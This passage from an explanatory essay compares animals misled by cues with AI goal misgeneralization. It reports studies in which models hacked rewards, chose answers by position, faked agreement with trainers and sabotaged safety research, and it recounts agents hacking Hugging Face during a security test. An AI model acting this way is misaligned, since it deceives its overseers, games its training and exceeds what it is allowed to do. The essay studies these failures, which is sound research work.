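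Neth also shows that pursuing a proxy is not always harmful. In one of his examples, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources force a trade-off between x and y. Maximizing x drives y to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy, through selection or action, can break its link with a goal.

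The mildest kind is regressional. A proxy is never perfect, so choosing the option with the highest score partly means selecting for errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. A male beetle that picks the largest female makes the same kind of error, since she may not be the most fertile. Such errors are a normal result of using a cue and do not amount to a trap.

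In the extremal variant, strong selection leads to cases outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. The beer bottle is a good example, because larger females lay more eggs, but anything much larger than a female is probably not a beetle. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple version of the problem, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the harm is weak. If huge errors, like a male beetle's response to a bottle, are common enough compared with huge values of the goal, then a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest scorers.

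Causal failure occurs when someone acts on a proxy that does not itself produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving reward models, which are programs that learn to score answers in place of a human judge. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

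People who manage animals sometimes tamper with their own cues in this way, though none of the animals in these cases does. Robertson and Blumstein mention restored river beds below dams, where salmon lay eggs but many of the young die when the water runs low. A manager who judged the restoration by the number of spawning fish would think it a success.

Poisoned bait and glue traps are adversarial cases, in which someone whose goals differ from the animal's breaks the link between a cue and what it normally indicates. A pest controller poisons food that seems safe to rats, and a grower uses the scent of a female moth to lure males into glue.

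Goodhart's law fits these cases imperfectly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* defines the effect in terms of a goal that the optimiser intends, but natural selection has no intentions, and a moth need not have any idea of leaving offspring. The definition also requires optimisation to cause the breakdown. Optimisation is partly the cause for the beetle, whose preference for size leads him to the bottle. The insect at a candle is better described as a case of distribution shift, because the link between brightness and "up" failed when someone lit a flame, not through any selecting or striving by the insect.

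The categories overlap too. A Mata Hari goat is adversarial because hunters made her, and extremal because she gives off an unusually strong signal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category seems too broad to be very useful. This is a fair complaint for the animal cases, because calling a glue trap "adversarial" identifies who arranged it but not whether the lure smells better than a female moth or merely the same.

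### Why an opponent changes the odds

Suppose a rule gives the right result in 990 of 1,000 randomly chosen new settings. If the animal also encounters new settings at random, the rule will be right about 99 per cent of the time. But an opponent, such as a pest controller, can choose the setting. Once he finds one of the ten in which the rule fails, he can reproduce it wherever he likes, and the rule will fail there every time.

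If the opponent arranges a share q of the animal's encounters, the rule's overall reliability falls to 0.99 × (1 − q). With the earlier values of B and C, responding does the animal more harm than good on average once q exceeds 3.8 per cent.

The more often a rule is right on average, the longer an opponent has to search for a failure. If the rule is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who tries settings at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure within 300 tries. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the same chance takes about 3,000 tries. But the opponent only has to find one such setting, and the rule then fails just as often there, whatever its average. Studying the animal shortens the search. Chemists who analysed the scent of female moths had a much better starting point than someone testing random substances.

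An opponent can exploit only the failures they can reproduce with reasonable effort. If all ten bad settings required a total solar eclipse, nobody could exploit them, and the 99 per cent would be a good guide. To judge how a rule will do against an opponent, one therefore has to know which failures exist and who could cause them, which the average doesn't show.

Experiments on AI systems have the same limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens as a system optimizes more strongly for a reward model's score. The systems tested were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and according to the paper, the measured trends may not hold for systems that can.

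## Blind reflex, false expectation or wrong goal

Healthy animals die in traps by following rules that have long worked, but what goes wrong inside the animal varies. A reflex may respond to the wrong input, in which case the animal may not be pursuing anything. An animal may pursue something it needs, such as food, but have a false expectation about what is in front of it. Or an agent may know the facts and still pursue a stand-in because that is what it wants.

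One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether the animal would act differently if it had the missing information. Someone who picks up a lemonade bottle full of weedkiller puts it down when a friend warns him. Some people sneeze when they step into bright sunlight, and telling them the light is harmless doesn't stop the sneeze. A smoker who has read the warning on the packet lights a cigarette anyway.

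The answer is no for both the sneeze and the cigarette, so we also have to ask whether the person finds another way when something blocks the usual one. A smoker tries another shop if the first has run out of cigarettes, but someone who sneezes in bright sunlight doesn't look for a brighter spot when a cloud covers the sun.

### Lamp, bait and lure

A moth's response to a lamp looks like a blind reflex. A fair test of this has to supply the missing information in a form the animal can take in. A flying insect probably has some sense of which way is up besides brightness, and Fabian and colleagues gave their simulated insect one. In their main example, the response to the lamp far outweighed that sense, so a real insect may already have some of the information it needs and still keep tilting its back toward the lamp. Insects also don't seem to seek out the light in other ways. Under the glowing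 sheet, they flew along without gathering round the lamp that lit it.

A rat that eats slow-acting bait doesn't know that the food will make it ill. Rats that survive a fast-acting poison learn this and refuse the bait. The poisoned rat's error is therefore a false expectation about the bait rather than a fault in its appetite for food.

The male moth at the lure is harder to classify. When he loses the scent, he casts from side to side and picks it up again, as an animal searching for a mate would. Some evidence suggests that male codling moths expect a whole female at the end of the plume, which would make the lure a case of false expectation. But a male that expected nothing would fly the same way if he surged upwind at each puff of scent and cast when it stopped.

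To help decide between these explanations, researchers could let male moths reach a lure without glue several times and see whether they stop following the scent. A control group would need the same amount of scent without reaching its source, because pheromone exposure alone can suppress mating. Glue traps can't answer the question because a male caught in the glue never gets a second try.

### Testing rats for goals

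A rat that refuses a food may not have a goal in mind. The food's taste could trigger eating at first and disgust after an illness. Psychologists therefore study something the rat does to get the food, such as pressing a lever, and then change how much the food is worth to it.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment to do this with illness. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let one group eat the pellets and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. A comparison group got the pellets and the injections at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything, and those that had linked the pellets with illness pressed it less than the comparison group.

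It matters that the lever delivered nothing during the test, because this means the rats could not have learned there that pressing it now led to something nasty. They seem to have combined two things they already knew: the lever brings pellets, and the pellets are no longer worth having.

Later experiments complicated this. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after the rats drank sugar solution, and the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again since the illness. Rescorla found that rats responded less even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues thought the results might differ because of how close the action was to the reward, so they trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar solution (half did these in the opposite order). Rats given an injection that made them ill straight after the session did less of the second action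 the next day than rats injected six hours later, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the solution again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second.

A rat can therefore have learned that a drink makes it ill and still start the sequence of actions that leads to the drink. This complicates the test, because an animal may have the missing information in a form that affects one of its actions but not another.

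Adams found that rats pressed a lever less for a spoiled food after moderate training, but kept pressing after long training. Psychologists call such an action a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) reports that many studies replicated this result, although López, Soto and Bura (2016) point to a contrary finding from 2002. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed less after already having some, even after at least 100 training sessions. How each trial begins can also matter. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) reports that rats quickly became insensitive to the reward's loss of value when the lever slid into the cage to signal each trial. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes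 five failed attempts to produce habits in people experimentally.

The same animal can also act from habit in one behavior and toward a goal in another. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice that had been trained for a long time kept pressing a lever for a reward that had lost its value, but their licking and their checks of the food tray still depended on the reward's current value. An observer would therefore judge the mice to be habitual or goal-directed depending on which behavior they watched.

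### The wasp that repeated herself

Insects are especially easy to dismiss as automatons, and the best-known example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in.

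In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to observations by the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous, and both took it from Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain. Fabre saw one wasp repeat herself forty times, but when he tested wasps of the same species in another colony, they began to drag the cricket straight in after a few repeats.

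Wooldridge's probable source also mentioned, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that had broken the routine. Two entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, had tested her on several days, and each time she gave up the inspection after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge left out both this and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

Later results were also mixed. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. The repeated visits may be useful. Some wasps go inside to turn round before they pull the prey in, and Brockmann thought re-entering the nest was a response to prey that easily gets stuck there.

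Keijzer suggests that people keep retelling the story partly because we automatically sort things into those that act for themselves and those that don't. We are tempted to sort the moth at the lamp the same way. The evidence for its reflex, which includes motion capture and an experiment with two lamps, is much better than a single anecdote, but it concerns how a moth holds its body near a light. It doesn't show that everything else a moth does is equally blind.

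### Wanting the stand-in

An animal need not be aiming at fitness, whether it runs on reflexes or goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that organisms carry out adaptations that helped their ancestors reproduce, and don't work out what would now spread their genes. He credited the idea to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who published it in 1992.

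His main example is taste. Sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to early humans, and people still like them in countries where too many calories do harm. Taste buds don't adjust to the diet. If they maximised fitness, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious.

This description covers both a moth's reflex and a person's plan to buy chocolate. Taste buds make a person want more of what he has just eaten, and he then works out how to get it. So Yudkowsky's claim rules out fitness as the goal in both cases but leaves open whether the animal has some other goal.

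Contraception is a clear case of a wrong goal, judged by what evolution selected for. For most of human history, people who wanted sex tended to have children, whether or not they wanted them. People who use contraception know how reproduction works and use that knowledge to prevent it. More information would not change their behavior, and if one method is unavailable, they look for another. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) uses the writer himself as an example. He knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, but this doesn't make him want reproduction instead. He says he does want children, but not enough to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, as someone trying to spread his genes might.

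People who use contraception fail only by the standard of natural selection, which they have no reason to adopt, so they aren't making a mistake. In the comparison with AI alignment, the makers of a system take the place of natural selection, but unlike natural selection, they care whether the system shares their standard.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how a trained system could end up in the same position. It distinguishes what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A system optimises in this sense only if it searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an internal objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, without doing any such search. Most organisms, such as plants, likewise only carry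 out rules that natural selection has favoured.

Training might produce a system that does this with the wrong objective. If the system optimises for a proxy that went along with the trainers' objective, Hubinger and colleagues call it proxy-aligned. They describe two simple forms, using a cleaning robot:

- In side-effect alignment, the robot wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This leaves the floors clean, so it scores well in training. Later it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep the same floor again.
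- In instrumental alignment, the robot wants as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor is a means to this, until it discovers the soil in a potted plant.

Sex before contraception resembles the sweeping robot, since children were a side effect of what people wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might settle on a proxy. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gets the same result with no calculation. Early humans couldn't even have known that genes existed, whereas food and pain are directly available to the senses. (They offer evolution as an evocative analogy that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny.)

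Extra information doesn't correct a wrong goal, as another of their robots illustrates. This one wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and it cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Once it learns the truth, it stops cleaning. The robot was useful only because of its false belief, whereas a warning would save the rat from the bait.

### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

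A trained system's goals, if it has any, are often hard to see, so later definitions rely on behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization for systems that learn to act by collecting a reward. It occurs when such a system gets little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something else. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system no longer does anything sensible.

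To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the system's path τ, meaning the sequence of situations it meets and actions it takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Here η is the weight each goal or rule gets before anyone looks at the path. If reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

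Suppose an insect trying to reach a lamp would circle it in 5 per cent of flights, and an insect that only turns its back to the light would circle it in 60 per cent. If these were the only two explanations, a single filmed orbit would favour the second by 12 to 1. But someone could add a third, that the insect's goal is to circle the lamp, which fits an orbit perfectly. The result then depends on how plausible we should consider that goal before seeing the orbit. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a bottle cap, whose behaviour fits the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

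*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, the problem is a capability failure. The paper provisionally defines a system as capable if getting it to do the task well would take only a little extra tuning compared with learning from scratch.

The table applies these ideas to the animals, treating survival and reproduction as the intended task.

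| Case | Would the missing information change its behaviour? | Does it find other ways to the stand-in? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect at a lamp | Probably not | No sign of it | Blind reflex, a capability failure |
| Rat eating slow poison | Yes, if it came in time | Yes, rats can learn new ways to get food | False expectation |
| Male moth at a lure | Unknown | Only by casting for the lost scent | False expectation or a chain of reflexes |
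| Jewel beetle on a bottle | Apparently not | Unknown | Possibly a misgeneralized goal |
| Person using contraception | No | Yes | Misgeneralized goal |

The rat is the hardest case for the formal definitions. It finds and eats food skilfully, as if its goal were to eat whatever tastes good and hasn't made it ill, so it might count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition alone. The extra condition seems to exclude it, because a rat that can't detect a slow poison isn't capable of avoiding it. But a rat can learn to refuse a bait after surviving one illness, which looks a lot like a little extra tuning. The better reason to exclude the rat is that its goal was not the problem, since it stops eating the bait once it learns that the bait made it ill.

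Of the nonhuman animals, the male jewel beetle comes closest to having a wrong goal. He can still mate with females, and he stays on the bottle even after he has had plenty of time to examine it. However, he may be unable to tell a bottle from a female, and the evidence comes from only a handful of males.

Most of the animal cases are closer to capability failure or false expectation than to a misgeneralized goal. Contraception is the only clear case of a misgeneralized goal, and it involves people, who can understand what selection favoured and ignore it. The distinction affects how much harm a system can do. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system whose skills break down can only cause accidents, whereas one that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

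### When the goal is a bundle of rules

A critic can reply that there may be no sharp distinction between having a goal and following rules. On this view, human wants are a bundle of responses to sweetness, warmth, pain and so on. If enough cue-driven rules work together, an animal will reach the same end from many starting points, and it may have no goal beyond those rules. The male moth's surging and casting would be a small set of such rules.

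The definitions differ on this point. Shah and colleagues require only behaviour that performs some task well, not an inner representation of a goal. By that standard, the male moth may have the goal of reaching the source of a scent, and the glue trap starts to look like goal misgeneralization. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a male that only surges and casts is not an optimiser, however reliably he finds females, because he doesn't search among possible plans.

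The experiments on rats and mice partly support the critic. After a little training, an animal's lever pressing can depend on the value of the food, but with much more training it can stop doing so. The same behavior in the same animal can therefore change from goal-directed to habitual.

But the behaviours still differ in degree, and researchers can measure the difference by blocking the usual route or changing what the outcome is worth. An insect at a lamp doesn't get round obstacles to reach the light, because it isn't heading there. A male moth can cope with gaps in a scent plume, and a person who wants to avoid pregnancy can cope with a closed pharmacy, a change of doctor or a move abroad. If a trained system could cope with as much disruption as that person can, its makers would find it just as hard to stop whether it was planning or following thousands of small rules.

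## Trained AI systems that pursue the wrong goal

Researchers can train the same program many times and change one thing each time, whereas they cannot rerun the evolution of moths with lamps in the forest. They can make a cue and the intended goal coincide throughout training, then separate the two and see which one the program follows. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first tests of this kind for misgeneralized goals. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a reward.

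### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles between them kills the character. The coin is the only reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 video game levels. The intended goal was to get the coin, which always lay against the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent that just headed right would also get it. The team then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

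An agent running to the right will pick up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how many in *CoinRun*, using 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. If the whole difference came from the agent seeking the coin in some levels and always reaching it there, it would have sought the coin in about 8 per cent of all levels. The true share is probably smaller, because the trained agent also avoids monsters, so it survives to pass more coins. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A version the team retrained to seek the coin got it in 71.70 per cent of levels, so many of the missed coins were within reach.

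Other checks suggest that the coin had at most a weak influence, though they differ slightly on whether it mattered at all. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin a little less often than one would expect if the coin were invisible. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

The agent could have been heading for the end wall rather than just moving right, since both led to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and these values were not measurably different when the coin was present. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, with the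 agent's actions following one (moving right) and the critic's estimates following the other (reaching the wall).

A few exceptions in training, where running right failed, made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

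The wrong goal was harder to train away in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, probably because the corner was still a fairly good guide to where the cheese was.

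In another maze, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test, keys outnumbered chests by two to one, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

A poor score in such a test could also mean that the agent had lost its skills. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the proxy goal, which is not used in training. In its version of the keys task, an agent could reach at most three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys probably gave too much weight to collecting them.

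### An agent that followed its partner

Shah and colleagues describe a misgeneralized goal that nobody intended to create. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner program that knew the order often went ahead of it. The agent learned to follow the partner and, if the partner disappeared partway through, to continue the order from memory.

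The intended goal was to visit the spheres in the right order, and the cue was the partner's path. To separate the two, the researchers introduced a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed this partner from sphere to sphere, collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It still steered well around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

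The agent had the information it needed to notice the problem, because its input included the rewards and penalties it had just received. But it had trained with a partner that knew the way, so it had little reason to learn that penalties were a sign to stop following. The training may also have made the partner unusually prominent to the agent, because it included an extra task of predicting where the partner was, although the agent got no reward for following the partner.

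In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. In training, each game lasted only 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often changed its own surroundings by destroying all the monsters. It then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it a reward. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

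### Wrong goals from right and wrong rewards

In all these experiments, the researchers had rewarded the right thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) discusses a different fault, reward misspecification, in which the reward does not match what the designers want. Reward hacking means exploiting such a fault to gain a high reward. In one of the paper's examples, people watching through a camera rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the claw only appeared to have grabbed it.

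Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two faults apart by checking how the system scores on its own reward when it misbehaves. The claw scored well because people mistakenly rewarded it. The CoinRun agent scored badly when it ran past the coin, because the reward was still for the coin.

A correct reward can lead to a wrong goal because the training cases may not be enough to identify the right one. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight a score:

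score = a × price + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The customer, Alice, dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and her true weights are a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3. The assistant could instead learn a = 1, b = −5 and c = 2, which would mean she likes high prices and night flights. The first three rows of the table show one of her past choices, assuming prices are in hundreds of dollars. The last two rows are new flights added here for illustration.

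| Flight | Score with Alice's true weights | Score with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past: 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

With either set of weights, the assistant picks the flight Alice chose in the past. Among the new flights, the wrong weights lead it to pick the more expensive one, which leaves at night, even though every example it learned from was correct.

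Ngo and colleagues point out that greater skill can make such an error worse. Suppose a system plans by combining a model of how the world works with a separate model of what is worth having. Improving the first model would make the system less likely to fail through incompetence, but if the second model is wrong, it would also make the system better at getting the wrong thing. For example, if the assistant that books Alice expensive night flights learned more about airlines, it would find even more expensive ones.

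With real products, it can be hard to tell whether the reward or the learned goal was at fault. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a shop, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative from mostly innocent questions and then applied that goal to a harmful one. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

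### Language models that learned to choose A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, did much the same thing to language models as moving the coin does to a CoinRun agent. They turned maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained ten small models on 1,266 of them, using reinforcement learning. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A. In the other, its position varied. Everything else was the same, and the reward was correct in every case. (The title mentions reward hacking, but by Langosco and colleagues' test this is a misgeneralized goal.)

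The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions, so that a model could no longer do well by always choosing A. After training in which the correct answer's position varied, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 per cent right and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After training in which the answer was always A, it got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing, and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy in the larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent. The largest Qwen models, however, stayed accurate and seldom relied on the shortcut.

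The models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, which made it possible to check whether they could still do the maths. Mishra and colleagues counted the answers in which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. One count compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and the other used a separate language model as a judge.

| Model | By number: varied training | By number: always-A training | By judge: varied training | By judge: always-A training |
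|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two methods give very different estimates of how often this happened, especially for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact rates are uncertain. But both show a large rise in the three most affected models. In one answer, the model explicitly rejected option A in its reasoning and then chose it.

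The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time on average after the always-A training, compared with 27 per cent after the varied training. Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful action and honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful action in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when it was option A, but never when it was option B, so the model had learned to prefer a position rather than harm. This test used a single question and the other was also small, so the results are better evidence that the habit can spread than of how often it does. Further training with varied positions only partly removed the habit.

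A language model can pick up the wrong rule without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed a model called Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When a new sum had one unknown, Gopher correctly asked for one value. But when they gave it 6 plus 2, which had no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

### Goals left over from earlier training

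Developers usually train current language models in several stages with different aims. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier stages affect later goals in much simpler agents. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the rest trained on one goal and then another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair. Many of the objects had a colour or shape that the agents had never seen.

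Nothing in the training required the agents to choose consistently between such objects. Brown and Young tested whether they did by giving each object a score s for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. The team fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairings and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent.

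An agent's preferences also depended on its training history. An agent first trained on one object still valued that object's features after training on another. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new object's other feature much less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what the agent ended up pursuing. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model inspired by psychologists' theories of how animals learn associations.

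These agents generally followed shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite after training an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. The agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The programs and objects differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

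Reward hacking starts with a goal that the trainers rewarded by mistake, but it can also affect behaviour that they never rewarded. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an example in 2025. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from their own production systems. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it faked agreement with its trainers' aims in half of its responses and tried to sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of cases.

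Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found some of the same effect without using Anthropic's production tasks. But in a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that it was hard to learn much from their experiments on one possible remedy, because rates of bad behaviour were low and margins of error were wide.

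An earlier experiment at OpenAI found less evidence that cheating leads to other bad behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o, a much larger model than those in the option-A study, on examples of reward hacking. The trained model scored zero on their main test of harmful behaviour, as did the version that had not learned to cheat. An internal feature that the researchers associated with a "toxic persona" did become more active in the trained model. The two companies trained and tested their models differently, so both results could be right. The difference shows that cheating doesn't always make a model behave badly elsewhere, or at least not in ways that every test detects.

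IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports experiments with both kinds of fault. In two of them, the reward was misspecified. In one, models summarising texts were rewarded for how many words and phrases overlapped with a reference text, and they learned to raise the overlap without writing better summaries. In the other, models could change their own score instead of solving the problem. A third experiment was closer to a misgeneralized goal. Harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and the models learned to rely on style, which happened to match the right answer, so they behaved safely in tests and unsafely elsewhere. IBM Research says that the models carried such tricks over to new tasks, and that models trained on their output also cheated more, but it gives no rates.

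### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. An incident that sounds like reward hacking is still weaker evidence about goals than an experiment. In the option-A study, the researchers could tell what had caused the habit because they knew exactly how the training of the two sets of models differed. Nobody had trained a matching set of OpenAI's agents without the suspected cause for comparison.

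The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a root cause investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Without an answer, it is hard to say whether the reward was wrong, or whether it was correct and the agents learned a different goal from it. The agents also shared a message board, so hundreds of them acting together cannot be counted as independent observations. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the records needed checking too.

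### Which animals the systems resemble

The CoinRun agent most resembles the moth in the popular story, which holds its course using a rule that used to work, rather than real moths at lamps, which are only correcting their posture.

The models that chose A are closer to a real moth, in which the light seems to outweigh any other sense of which way is up. A model could likewise work out the right answer and still choose A. Nobody tested whether the models would work around an obstacle to choosing A, so "reflex" may describe this behavior better than "goal".

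The agent that followed its partner resembles a rat that prefers a food because it smelled that food on another rat. Both rely on a companion's behaviour, which is usually a good guide, and can't tell when it isn't. But a rat that falls ill after eating the food can learn to refuse it, whereas the agent kept following its partner despite repeated penalties.

The agent that hoarded keys is like people who eat too much sugar. Keys were scarce in training, as sugar was for early humans, and the agent kept collecting them when they were plentiful. The agents that chose objects by colour or shape resemble the jewel beetle, which tries to mate with bottles because they share some features with females.

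Reward hacking has no good match in the animal examples, because natural selection has no intentions and so can't reward the wrong thing by mistake. The model that faked agreement with Anthropic's aims is a little like a person who uses contraception, since it had some grasp of what its trainers wanted and did something else. But its trainers had already rewarded it for cheating, so it is not a clear case of a model learning the wrong goal from a correct reward.

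## How misfiring rules are corrected

Animals escape traps in three ways. Over generations, selection can change the rule, or it can change the body so that following the rule no longer kills the animal. Within its lifetime, an animal can also learn to respond differently.

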